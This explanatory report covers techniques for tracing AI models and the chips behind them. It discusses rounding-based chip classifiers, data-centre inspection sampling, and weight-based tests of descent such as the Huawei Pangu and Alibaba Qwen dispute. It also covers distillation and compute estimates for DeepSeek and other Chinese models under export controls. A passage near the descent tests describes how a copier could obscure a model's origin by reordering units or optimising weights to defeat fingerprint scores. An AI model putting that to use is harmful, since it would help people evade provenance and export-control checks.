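When the model always chose its most likely token, the classifier identified the chip every time, and 113 well-chosen prompts were enough. Chat services usually add randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature. At temperatures of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, average accuracy for the chip fell to 78, 59 and 58 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Accuracy levelled off after 10 to 20 repetitions of each prompt. It fell to between 34 and 42 per cent when the researchers had trained the classifier at a different temperature from the model's.

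An investigator also has to know the model and its hidden instructions, and must build a reference system for every candidate. Wimbauer and colleagues call this infeasible for the proprietary systems of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Such a classifier can also choose only from the chips in its training data. If a provider used a Blackwell chip and the training data included nothing newer than Hopper, the classifier would name one of the older chips. Neither this study nor Zhang's tested Blackwell, so neither shows that answers can distinguish Blackwell from Hopper, the two generations at the centre of the Chinese cases.

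### Which changes leave a consistent trace

Even at temperature zero, commercial services often answer the same question differently. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this mainly to changes in the number of requests a server handles together (the batch size), rather than to random noise in the chip. A different batch size changes how the software divides up the sums. Users can't see how busy the server is, so the variation looks random to them, although the operator could reproduce it.

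Cankaya tested how far this holds by running models on rented Nvidia chips with unmodified software and comparing the resulting numbers digit by digit. Repeated runs of the same set-up gave identical results in nearly every case. The exceptions involved a few routines for models with compressed weights, in which the order of addition depends on which part of the chip finishes first. Cankaya then changed one part of the set-up at a time:

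| Change | Effect on the results |
|---|---|
| Number format or compression of the weights | Largest difference |
| Software routine for attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones | Next largest |
| Chip model | Next |
| Number of requests handled together | Usually smaller, and none when the model reads a prompt longer than about 4,000 tokens |
| Wording of the other requests | None |
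| Placing different layers of the model on different chips | None |
| A different physical card of the same chip model | None |

The chip model affects a computation's results more than the batch size does, so an inspector who repeats the computation on the wrong chip can't tell whether the operator reported the batch size correctly. To solve this, Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on an ordinary processor. It reproduced the results of the A100, L40, L40S and H100 exactly. In one test of an attention step, all of the roughly 71 million intermediate numbers matched. Cankaya also wrote a Blackwell profile for the program but reports no comparison with a physical Blackwell chip.

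Because different cards gave identical results, rounding can reveal a chip's model but not which individual chip it is. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising individual chips by their physical characteristics, so that an inspector could check where a particular chip is. They report re-identification rates of up to 100 per cent in small tests.

### The chip that answers and the chip that trained

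All these methods identify the chip running the model, not the one that trained it, because they detect rounding that happens while the finished model generates answers.

The rounding in a model's answers comes from the chips running it, which may not be the chips that trained it. Suppose Tarn, the company in Belmark, trained its model on forbidden K9 chips but now serves customers from older chips that it bought legally. The answers would carry the older chips' rounding, and the investigator would find nothing wrong. If Tarn had instead trained only on permitted chips, and a hosting company in Arden downloaded the weights and ran them on K9s, the answers would point to the K9 even though Tarn had never used one. Training also involves rounding, but to use it as evidence, an auditor would have to replay the run with the developer's records.

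A chip's trace in a closed model's answers could still help if the law restricted any use of the chip, including serving customers. Reliable evidence that a company's own service ran on Blackwell chips would then bear directly on the breach. It would also show that the company had access to those chips, which would make their use in training more plausible. The investigator would have to confirm that the company, not a reseller, was answering. They would also need reference results from the model, which a closed developer would have to supply or let an inspector produce.

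An outsider can detect changes in an AI service without the developer's help. Chauvin and colleagues sent a single letter to 189 services every hour for more than four months and compared the probabilities of the first token in the reply. A year of hourly checks on one service costs about 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices. The test can detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, but it doesn't distinguish a new chip from a new model or a software update. A sudden shift in the week after a suspected chip delivery would therefore be a lead, but weak evidence by itself.

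### Checking a declared data centre

The method is far more useful when an operator has agreed to inspection and must declare its equipment. The inspector then only has to check whether the declared chip produces the recorded numbers, instead of guessing the chip from a list of candidates. For Cankaya's test, the operator would record the chip model, the exact weights, how it divided the model among chips, the software versions and how many requests it processed together at each step. It would also save a short fingerprint of one block of numbers from late in each computation, because any earlier difference would almost certainly change the fingerprint.

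The inspector would recompute a random sample. If a share p of the records is false and the inspector checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If one record in a thousand is false, a sample of 3,200 has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one false record. The required sample doesn't grow with the size of the data centre, and Cankaya estimates that tens to hundreds of ordinary processors could do the checking.

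This check would expose an operator that declared H100s but ran another type of chip, or that secretly changed its software in a way that affected the numerical results. It wouldn't reveal undeclared machines, because they would produce no records to sample. It also wouldn't always show how many requests were processed together. DeepSeek reports using routines for V4 that give the same result whatever that number is, so an inspector couldn't check it from the outputs. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require routines whose results do depend on it.

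Cankaya tested only the running of finished models. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each weight. Some common routines for this pass add numbers in an order that varies from run to run. Developers can choose repeatable alternatives, but Cankaya has not yet shown that an inspector could reproduce a training computation to the last digit.

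## Whether one model descends from another: Pangu and Qwen

Starting values in a model's weights point to the chips that initialised it, and rounding in its answers points to the chips that serve it. Neither shows whether the publisher trained the model from scratch. In July 2025, a little-known group of researchers publicly disputed this question with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company.

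Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a language model, on 30 June (Zhang Yushuo, 2025, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). It presented the model as the first large model built entirely on Ascend, its own AI chips (The Star, 2025, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*). On 4 July a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on the code-sharing site GitHub arguing that Huawei had built Pangu from Qwen 2.5 14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

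### The computing inside inherited weights

A developer that starts from another company's trained weights also benefits from the computing that produced them. Suppose Tarn, the company in Belmark, takes a model that another firm trained for ten weeks on K9 chips and continues training it for two weeks on permitted chips of similar speed. The resulting model took twelve weeks of computing, of which Tarn's chips did two. Tarn could truthfully say that all its own work ran on permitted chips. Anyone who assumed that Tarn's chips had done all the training would overestimate their computing by a factor of six.

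The same reasoning applies to the Pangu dispute, whether or not anyone alleged that Huawei broke a chip rule. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), the paper that made the accusation, notes that Huawei faces significant restrictions on advanced chips and suggests that it was under pressure to show what its Ascend chips could do. That motive is conjecture. But a model trained from scratch on Ascend would show that a Chinese company can complete a whole training run without Nvidia, while a model that began as Qwen would show only that Ascend chips can continue one. Huawei's own contribution could still have been large, since its technical report claims training on 13 trillion tokens, according to the same paper. The accusation therefore cast more doubt on the claim that Pangu was trained from scratch than on the claim that it was trained on Ascend.

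### Comparing the spread of attention weights

The attention step in each layer of a language model uses four blocks of weights, called query, key, value and output. Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of each block, a measure of how widely its numbers spread around their average. They did this for every layer, which gave four curves per model showing how the spread changes from the first layer to the last.

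They then rescaled every curve to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that only its shape counts, and calculated the correlation between matching curves from two models. If the spreads are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05 in one model and 0.04, 0.06 and 0.10 in another, the correlation is 1. If the models have different numbers of layers, the method stretches the shorter curve to fit the longer one.

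The correlations between Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen 2.5 14B were 0.867 for the query blocks, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, averaging 0.927. Most other pairs among twelve models fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The researchers also found a close match in the feed-forward weights, the part of each layer that processes tokens one at a time.

Pangu and Qwen have different structures, so the paper had to explain how one could become the other. Qwen 2.5 14B is a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. Pangu is a mixture of experts, which activates only a few of its many smaller sub-networks for each token. A developer can convert a dense model into a mixture of experts by copying its weights into the new structure and continuing to train, a process called upcycling. Alibaba did this openly when it made Qwen1.5-MoE from a smaller dense model, and the attention curves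 of those two models also stayed very similar.

### Huawei's answer

Noah's Ark Lab, Huawei's AI research division, replied on 5 July. It denied that Pangu came from "incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and said it had made its own design innovations. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei's AI Lab Fends Off Accusations It Copied Rival Models* (2025) adds that the lab acknowledged using open-source code, called this common practice, and said it had followed the licences.

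That acknowledgement covers one piece of HonestAGI's evidence. Zhang Xinyue (2025), writing for the news site TMTPost, reports that the accusers had found a notice in Huawei's published code reading "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused Alibaba's code. But that code only defines the network's structure, and a company can train its own weights for the same structure, so the notice adds little to the case that Pangu's weights came from Qwen.

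The accusers were hard to identify. Zhang Xinyue describes an unnamed author who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, while the paper lists six names and no affiliation except the group's. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy survives, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. The accusers' anonymity matters less than it would if the case rested on testimony, because anyone can download both models and repeat the calculation.

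If Huawei kept a training transcript, it could have offered a more direct rebuttal than a denial. Copies of the weights from early in a run that started from random values would not resemble Qwen's.

### How far unrelated models can correlate

The obvious objection to the test is that two models can have similar curves even if neither was derived from the other. Qwen 2.5 14B has 48 layers, and the method reduces its roughly 14 billion weights to 192 numbers, four per layer. Neighbouring layers tend to have similar spreads, so these numbers are not independent. Two curves that rise steadily from the first layer to the last will correlate strongly whatever their origin, and companies with similar training recipes may well produce similar curves. HonestAGI's own comparison also gives reason for caution, because correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9.

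*SeedPrints* put the objection to a direct test. Its researchers trained small 12-layer models from different seeds on the same collection of web text, then continued training them on new data. They used 0.8 as the threshold for a match:

| Second stage of training | Relation to the reference model | Correlation of attention spreads | Verdict at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's stories | Descendant | 1.000 | Correct |
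| Children's stories | Different seed, no shared weights | 0.950 | Wrong |
| Computer code | Descendant | 0.489 | Wrong |
| Computer code | Different seed, no shared weights | 0.445 | Correct |

An unrelated model scored 0.950, above the 0.927 reported for Pangu. This was a hard case for the test, because the two models had learned from the same texts twice over, and it seems unlikely that Huawei and Alibaba used data that similar. On a benchmark of 58 larger public models, the same study found that HonestAGI's measure separated derived from independent models almost perfectly. So 0.927 was a good reason to investigate Huawei's model, but weak proof of descent. Setting a threshold for such a measure requires knowing how often unrelated models pass it, and twelve models are too few to estimate that. *modelDNA* (2026), a later tool for checking descent, uses the same measure as its main signal,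 but it takes its expected ranges from HonestAGI's paper, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

### Lining up the two vocabularies

In *Matrix-Driven Instant Review*, Ruichong Zhang (2025) of Tsinghua University tested the same pair using far more of the weights. Zhang began with the embedding tables. A position within a token's row has no fixed meaning, so two runs that start from different random values will arrange what the model learns about a token differently across the row.

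The method takes the tokens that both models have in their vocabularies and calculates the rotation that brings the rows of one table as close as possible to the rows of the other. The null hypothesis, which the test assumes until the evidence contradicts it, is that the models are unrelated and every rotation is equally likely to be the best fit. If one model inherited the other's weights, the best rotation will match each column almost exactly with itself, or with a single other column if somebody has shuffled them.

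Zhang measures how close the rotation is to a simple match or shuffle with a number c, which equals the length of the row, n, when the fit is perfect. The chance that unrelated models would reach a given c is roughly

p ≈ n! × exp(−c² ÷ 2)

The factor n! is the number of ways to shuffle n positions. It is needed because the method picks the shuffle that fits best, which makes a good fit by chance more likely.

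Pangu and Qwen have 101,486 tokens in common and rows of 5,120 numbers, so n is 5,120. Under the formula, unrelated models then have almost no chance of scoring above about 280. Pangu and Qwen scored 3,862, with a p-value below 10^−3,000,000. Zhang cautions that this p-value assumes exact arithmetic and that rounding errors could, in a bad case, halve the score. Even half the score would be almost seven times 280. The p-values for the attention and feed-forward weights were similarly tiny.

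Zhang's controls make the result more convincing. The test found no significant link between DeepSeek-V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, despite their similar structures, or between Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models of the same size. Zhang also trained four models, one for each combination of two random seeds and two datasets. Models trained on the same data with different seeds did not match.

Models trained from the same seed on different data did match, however, so a positive result can mean that two models shared starting values but not training. Developers do reuse seeds, and DePue found the same one in two DeepSeek models. But for this to explain Pangu's resemblance to Qwen, Huawei would need to have generated the same starting values as Alibaba on a different kind of chip, and the resemblance would need to have lasted through trillions of tokens of separate training. It is much more plausible that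 Pangu inherited the resemblance from Qwen.

The test treats the two models alike, so it can't show which descends from the other. Zhang infers the direction from release dates, since Huawei released Pangu about nine months after Alibaba released Qwen 2.5 14B. The case that the two models share weights is strong despite Huawei's denial. Searching Pangu for the Nvidia layouts that DePue looks for would also be worthwhile, because a model that Huawei initialised on Ascend chips should not have one.

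### Biases left by the seed

*SeedPrints* tests whether one model descends from another by comparing their seed-dependent biases. An investigator feeds both models thousands of sequences of random numbers in place of text, then lists the outputs that each model favours least. Training tends to push up the scores of correct answers, and the researchers found the least favoured outputs more stable. For each output on both lists, the method ranks the random inputs by how strongly they make each model favour that output, giving one ranking per model, and measures how well the two rankings agree.

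If the models are unrelated, the agreement should be similar to the agreement between two tables of random numbers. The test generates such tables and checks whether the real agreement is higher, counting a p-value below 0.01 as evidence of common descent.

The correlation between a model's biases before and after training settles at only about 0.006. With 10,000 inputs, chance alone moves the correlation for one output by about 0.007, so a single output is not enough to detect the signal. If 100 outputs were independent, chance would move their average by only about 0.0007, and a correlation of 0.006 would be about nine standard deviations above chance.

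In the experiments, each trained model matched its own starting point, with p-values from 0.007 down to 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. Starting points from different seeds gave p-values between 0.21 and 0.68, as expected for unrelated models. Models trained on the same texts in the same order but from different seeds did not match either, so the method avoids the error that HonestAGI's measure made on the children's stories.

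Like Zhang's test, it detects a common starting point, so an investigator still has to work out whether any trained weights changed hands.

### Comparing the remainder of each block

Most language models consist of residual blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) multiply the weight matrices in a block's feed-forward part to get one square matrix, M, which summarises how the block would act without the non-linear steps between the matrices.

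Training gives M a pattern that all such networks have in common, with large values along the diagonal. A test based on that pattern alone did worse than guessing at telling relatives from strangers. Thakur and Khoury therefore split the matrix into two parts:

M = (tr(M) ÷ d) × I + E

Here d is the width of M, tr(M) is the sum of its diagonal, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The remainder E is the part specific to the model. For example, if M is a two-by-two matrix with −3 and −1 on its diagonal, their average is −2, so E has −1 and 1 on its diagonal and the same off-diagonal entries as M.

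The method scales every remainder to the same length, compares each one with the remainder from the matching block in the other model, and averages the results over all blocks. Identical models score 1, and unrelated models should score near 0 because independent random starting weights lead to unconnected remainders.

An investigator sets a threshold by scoring the reference model against several models known to be independent and taking the highest score. For Llama 2 7B, Meta's open model, Thakur and Khoury compared it with seven public models with the same structure, and none scored more than 0.0004. Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 scored 0.995, and Vicuna, an outside group's fine-tuned version, 0.996.

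The formal guarantee is much weaker than this gap suggests. With n independent comparison models, the smallest p-value the method can support is 1 ÷ (n + 1), or 12.5 per cent for seven models. The seven include two pairs in which both models are successive versions from one developer, so they may not be fully independent. Thakur and Khoury acknowledge that they have few independent models to calibrate against.

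The method can compare only models with the same depth and width, and it is designed for models with one feed-forward network per block, so it would need adapting for a mixture-of-experts model such as Pangu.

### Shuffled copies as a yardstick

A comparison group of other companies' models is always small. *Independence Tests for Language Models*, by Zhu and colleagues, describes how an investigator can create a comparison group from the suspect model itself. Reordering the units in a network's hidden layers, along with their connections, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. If the training method also treats all orders alike, each reordered copy was as likely to come out of the training run as the actual model.

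The null hypothesis is that the two models started from independent random values, whatever data they were trained on. If that is true, the suspect should resemble the reference model no more closely than shuffled copies of the suspect do. When an investigator makes 99 copies and the suspect resembles the reference more closely than any of them, the p-value is 1 per cent. Unlike Thakur and Khoury's threshold, this test needs no outside models, and making more copies can give a smaller p-value.

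Zhu and colleagues ran tests of this type on all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every pair that was not independent. A copier could defeat the simplest version by shuffling the units before publication, because the stolen model would then look like one of the random copies. They therefore developed another test that matches units by how they respond to inputs. It doesn't give an exact p-value, but it can locate inherited parts inside a model that is otherwise new. That would help with a model such as Kimi K2.7-Code, in which Moonshot seems to have added new weights to old ones.

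### After fine-tuning, merging and pruning

A company that takes another's model will usually change it, for honest reasons or to hide its origin. Besides fine-tuning, it may merge models by averaging their weights, or prune one by deleting weights or whole units. The tests hold up to most of this, but to different degrees:

| Change | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama 2 on 500 billion tokens to make CodeLlama | *SeedPrints* | Detected, p = 0.002 |
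| The same | Thakur and Khoury | 0.336, against at most 0.0004 for unrelated models |
| The same | Attention-weight spread | 0.948 |
| Further pre-training, from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | Ruichong Zhang | Detected, p below 10 to the power of −3,600,000 |
| Merging public models | *SeedPrints* and attention-weight spread | Both separated merged from independent models perfectly |
| Merging in a small fine-tuning add-on | Thakur and Khoury | 0.996 or higher |
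| Pruning 30 to 70 per cent of a small model's weights | Thakur and Khoury | 0.855 or higher, against at most 0.004 for unrelated models |
| Pruning Llama 3.1 8B to make Llama 3.2 1B | Ruichong Zhang | Detected in the embedding table, not in the feed-forward layers |

CodeLlama is the most informative example because three methods examined it. Its fine-tuning was a large run of 500 billion tokens, which cut the score of Thakur and Khoury by about two thirds, but the score was still very far from those of unrelated models. A plain comparison of all the weights missed the relation because it gave CodeLlama a similarity of only 0.686, below the 0.8 threshold.

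A positive result is harder to interpret if a developer merges several models or copies only some layers. Thakur and Khoury's score then roughly reflects how much of the model is inherited, but doesn't show which blocks. An investigator trying to divide the computing among the model's ancestors would need a test that can examine the parts separately.

A deliberate copier could try to hide a model's origin in other ways. Reordering units or rescaling them in compensating ways leaves the model's behaviour intact. Thakur and Khoury found that these changes did not affect their score, though simpler comparisons lost most of their signal. They also tried optimising a small model to lower its score. Bringing the score down to the level of unrelated models reduced performance by only 1.5 per cent, while pushing it reliably below that level reduced performance by 12 per cent. If the same holds for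 large models, a careful copier would probably accept the 1.5 per cent loss. Ruichong Zhang suspects that further training at a high learning rate, with larger steps at each adjustment, might also defeat the embedding test, especially if the developer trained the vocabulary this way.

Several tests can therefore detect descent in fine-tuned models, ordinary merges and lightly pruned models, but a negative result is much less reassuring when the suspect has a motive to hide the model's origin.

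### Publishers and base weights

Huawei denied using Qwen's weights, but many companies openly build on other companies' models. *Models don't have passports*, an August 2026 study by Cisco and the company VAIL, examined Nvidia's Nemotron models. Some started from Alibaba's Qwen weights, some from Meta's Llama and some from Nvidia's own. Nvidia is American, so the publisher's nationality doesn't show which of these models started from Chinese weights.

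The study used three kinds of evidence. Documentation carried the most authority, and a model counted as based on Qwen only if its release papers named the parent model or the method used to derive it. Cisco compared weights across a catalogue of 184 models, using a score that combined five measurements. VAIL compared behaviour by running 1,159 models on fixed inputs and condensing the outputs into a numerical profile.

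For each Nemotron model, the researchers counted how many of its closest neighbours were Qwen models. They looked at the nearest 15 in Cisco's catalogue and the nearest 100 in VAIL's:

| Documented base weights | Qwen share of neighbours, by weights | Qwen share of neighbours, by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| Nvidia's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

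Both methods put the three groups in the order that the documents predict. In 100,000 random shuffles of the labels, an ordering as strong as the real one hardly ever appeared (p = 0.00001 for weights and 0.00002 for behaviour). Qwen ancestry therefore remains detectable after another company has trained and renamed a model.

These are averages over groups and would be poor evidence against a particular company. Even for models that do descend from Qwen, about four in five of the nearest neighbours by weights were not Qwen models. To declare a particular pair related, Cisco requires official documentation, a check of the weights files themselves, or an authoritative analysis by a third party, so similarity alone is not enough. Huawei's documentation names no parent for Pangu, so a finding that it descends from Qwen would depend, by Cisco's standard, on whether Ruichong Zhang's analysis counted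 as authoritative.

In the middle row, Nemotron models with Nvidia's own base weights had almost exactly as many Qwen neighbours by weights as the catalogue average predicts, but noticeably more by behaviour. Nvidia has disclosed that it used Qwen models to generate some of its training data, which could make the models behave more like Qwen without any shared weights. The two companies' catalogues and methods differ, so the contrast is only suggestive. Similar structures or shared training texts could also have produced it.

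### Distillation

Tests of descent stop working when one model is trained on another's outputs. Thakur and Khoury distilled small models and confirmed that the students agreed with their teachers more often than before. But the students' weights scored about 0.002 against their teachers', no higher than those of unrelated models, because the students had started from their own random values.

*SeedPrints* reports perfect detection of distilled models, which seems to contradict this. Those students probably started with weights from the model they were compared with, as many published distilled models do, so the test would have detected the inherited weights. *modelDNA* notes that two earlier projects, which reconstructed family trees for whole collections of models, also listed distillation among the cases they could not handle.

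Zhu and colleagues treat a distilled model as independent, whereas the standard Cisco follows counts formal distillation as descent. That standard does not count training on text that another model generated. A rule against "derived" models would therefore cover different companies depending on which definition it used.

In 2026, developers in the United States alleged that Chinese laboratories had distilled their models, citing their own usage logs rather than weight tests. A provider's log can record which account sent which questions, when, and what the model answered. Large numbers of systematic questions from connected accounts would be reason to suspect distillation. The accuser would still have to tie the accounts to a particular laboratory, perhaps through payments or network addresses. It would also have to show that the laboratory used the answers for training, because a customer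 might collect the same answers to test a product or compare models.

Outsiders can't check such an accusation as they can the one against Huawei. The provider has a commercial interest in the outcome and holds the logs, which it may be unable to publish without exposing customers or its detection methods. The accused laboratory can't examine the logs either. Similar behaviour between the two models would support the claim, but the Nemotron results show that similarity can have many other explanations.

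Proof of distillation would also not show which chips the student was trained on, because its training run used hardware separate from the teacher's. But distillation affects estimates of how much hardware the student needed. A student can learn from a teacher's answers what would otherwise have taken more computing to learn, so a Chinese model that performs as well as an American one may have used fewer chips.

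## How many chips a run needed

An outsider can't tell from a model's performance how much computing its training took, because distillation can replace some of that training. Estimators instead use the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on to work out how many chips the run would have needed, and for how long. Accusers use the result to challenge a developer's account of its hardware or to judge the scale of a suspected breach.

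### From text to chips

Each time a token passes through a network in training, every weight in use takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights costs about twice as much again, so each active weight needs roughly six operations per token. The total for the run is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights active for each token and D is the number of tokens. In a mixture of experts, N is far smaller than the whole model. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token.

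The number of chips follows from the total:

chips = C ÷ (s × u × t)

Here s is the chip's rated speed in operations per second, t is the length of the run in seconds, and u is the utilisation, the share of the rated speed that the chips achieve. Utilisation is well below 100 per cent in large runs because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

Anyone can work out N from a model's published weights, but N is secret if the model is closed. Nvidia's data sheets give s once the type of chip is known. The other three inputs, D, u and t, come from the developer's logs, so an outsider has to trust the developer's figures or guess.

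Old models are a poor guide for those guesses. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites a breakdown by the research group Epoch AI of how computing for leading models has grown since 2018. Each year developers used about 1.7 times as many chips, ran them for 1.5 times as long, and had chips 1.4 times as fast. If the trend held, runs would be about 2.25 times as long as two years earlier, and an estimator who assumed the old length would overestimate the number of chips by the same factor.

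### DeepSeek-V3's declared budget

DeepSeek published enough about V3 for outsiders to check the arithmetic. Its December 2024 technical report lists 2,048 H800 chips and 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). That is 1,361 hours per chip, or about 57 days. Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million of the GPU-hours, or about 54 days. The rest went to teaching the model to handle longer texts and to fine-tuning.

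Pre-training took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, operations according to the formula. To finish in the declared time, each chip would have had to average about 343 trillion operations a second. The H800 is rated at about 990 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic, so utilisation would have been 35 per cent, which is normal for a large run. DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, where the rated speed is twice as high, and utilisation measured against that rating would have been 17 per cent. Utilisation figures are comparable only when they use the same rating.

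If DeepSeek had declared 256 chips for the same 54 days, each chip would have needed to average about 2.7 quadrillion operations a second. That exceeds even the H800's 8-bit rating of about 2 quadrillion, so the declaration would have been false.

Passing this check is weaker evidence than failing it, because DeepSeek supplied both the token count and the chip count, and halving both would leave the implied utilisation just as plausible. The check shows that V3's declared figures are consistent with each other and 2,048 H800s were enough for the run DeepSeek described.

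### What the 57 days leave out

DeepSeek also multiplied its GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 each, which gave $5.576 million. The technical report says that this covers only the official training run, and not earlier research or experiments with the model's structure, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries and the price of buying the chips, but many commentators took it as the cost of creating V3.

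The earlier experiments matter for tracing because they may have run on other hardware. In 2025 DeepSeek disclosed that it had trained R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 512 H800s. It also acknowledged owning A100s, an older and more tightly restricted chip, and using them for preparatory work. A developer can therefore declare its final run accurately without revealing most of the chips that contributed to the model.

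### DeepSeek's total stock of chips

The public argument in early 2025 was mostly about how many chips DeepSeek had altogether. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, said in January that he understood it had about 50,000 H100s, but gave no evidence. The research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 chips of the Hopper generation, but only about 10,000 of them H100s, with about 10,000 H800s and most of the rest H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

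Neither estimate contradicts the declared budget. If DeepSeek had 50,000 chips, the V3 run would have occupied about 4 per cent of them for eight weeks. The types of chip matter more than the total, because Nvidia could lawfully sell the H800 to China until October 2023 and the H20 until April 2025, but never the H100. If SemiAnalysis was right, the H100s were the suspicious chips, and DeepSeek had enough of them to train V3 several times over.

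*DeepSeek Unmasked*, an April 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of Nvidia chips that the United States currently restricted from export to China. By then the restrictions covered H800s and H20s that Chinese companies had bought legally, so the count may include legal purchases. The committee also wrote to Nvidia at the time, demanding information about its sales to China and South-East Asia. The report relied on outside estimates of the size of DeepSeek's stock and did not publish an inventory or any sales records.

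In June 2025, after an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s, Nvidia said its own review indicated that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. Nvidia is better placed than most to know who bought its chips, but it also had an obvious interest in the answer, and it didn't publish the review.

Computing estimates can't settle whether DeepSeek used H800s or H100s. The two chips have the same rated speed for this kind of arithmetic and differ mainly in how fast they exchange data with other chips, so 2.664 million GPU-hours is plausible for both. The model's weights don't distinguish them either. DeepSeek's technical report describes reserving 20 of each chip's 132 streaming multiprocessors (SMs) for managing communication, which makes good sense on a chip with slower links. This is the best public evidence for the H800, though it comes from DeepSeek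 itself.

### The estimate of 12,000 Blackwells

DePue's figures for the 2026 models rest on less information. He estimated the number of chips for each run from the model's size and the training data it would need, and assumed that the chips that initialised each model also trained it. Fakti.bg's *AI's "DNA" reveals China's secrets* gives his figures as about 4,500 Blackwells for Kimi K3, 3,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 12,000 for all five runs. For V4-Flash, Kasanmascheff reports 1,000 to 1,500 chips running for six to eight weeks. That leaves 3,000 to 3,500 for MiniMax-M3 and Ling-3.1-flash together.

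The number of active weights is the most reliable input for estimating how many chips a run needed. Latent Space (2026) puts it at about 104 billion for K3, and 4o4 AI's *Build with DeepSeek V4 Using NVIDIA Blackwell and GPU Accelerated Endpoints* gives 49 billion for V4-Pro and 13 billion for V4-Flash. The number of chips isn't proportional to the number of active weights, because runs also differ in length and in the amount of training text.

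Running the formula backward gives the amount of training text that the K3 estimate assumes. A GB200 chip is rated at about 2.5 quadrillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 35 per cent utilisation, which is DePue's assumption for V4-Flash, 4,500 of them would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 75 days, nearly eight times V3's total. Dividing that by six operations per token for each of 104 billion weights gives 41 trillion tokens. Financial Express reports that DePue expected the run to last two to three months, which would mean 33 to 49 trillion tokens. That is plausible for a model released in 2026, but Moonshot would have to confirm it.

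### Changing one assumption

Utilisation is the easiest input to vary, because the number of chips is inversely proportional to it. The table keeps the text and the length of each run fixed and assumes that 35 per cent underlies all the estimates:

| Utilisation | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | All five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7,875 | 5,250 | 21,000 |
| 25% | 6,300 | 4,200 | 16,800 |
| 35% | 4,500 | 3,000 | 12,000 |
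| 50% | 3,150 | 2,100 | 8,400 |

A developer's engineers could plausibly achieve any of these. The 35 per cent matches what DeepSeek's declared figures imply for V3, but V3 was trained on Hopper chips, which engineers had been using for longer. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) lists unreliability and downtime among the GB200's problems. Time lost to faults lowers the average over a whole run.

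The amount of training text matters just as much. If DeepSeek had trained V4-Flash on the same 14.8 trillion tokens as V3, the run would have taken about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, because the model has only 13 billion active weights. About 350 Blackwells could have done that in seven weeks at 35 per cent utilisation. That count is roughly a quarter to a third of DePue's central estimate, but within his wider range of 250 to 4,500 chips. The Vanguard reports that the researchers said they were not confident in their chip counts.

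The total of 12,000 adds up five clusters, and it may also count some chips more than once if the companies rented their computing. V4-Pro, K3 and Ling-3.1-flash share the 152-SM layout and came out about three months apart, so one data centre with 4,500 such chips could have trained all three in turn. MiniMax-M3 could have followed V4-Flash on the same 148-SM machines. In that extreme case, 8,000 chips or fewer would have been enough for all five runs.

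DePue's cost figures have the same uncertainty, and they also depend on an uncertain chip price. He derived a price of roughly $70,000 per chip from a press report that 36,000 Blackwells installed in Malaysia for ByteDance, TikTok's owner, would cost more than $2.5 billion. At that price, K3's cluster would cost about $315 million and V4-Pro's about $210 million. The Russian article *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* gives a total of more than $500 million for the five runs.

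These are prices for buying the hardware, so comparing them with V3's $5.576 million would be misleading. If Moonshot's chips last four years, a 75-day run uses up about 5 per cent of their life, or $16 million of the $315 million, before electricity. A company that rented the chips would have paid only for the run. The purchase prices do roughly indicate how much equipment somebody had to obtain, which an export investigator would want to know.

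### What the arithmetic can settle

Estimates of this kind can't identify the chip, because a larger number of slower chips can do the same work. Nvidia reports that its GB200 systems, which use Blackwell chips, pre-trained Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 2.2 times as fast as Hopper systems in a test with 512 chips. At that ratio, about 9,900 Hopper chips could have trained K3 in the same 75 days, or 4,500 could have done it in five and a half months. The figure of 4,500 Blackwells is no extra evidence that Moonshot used Blackwells, because DePue took the chip type from the fingerprint and put it into the formula.

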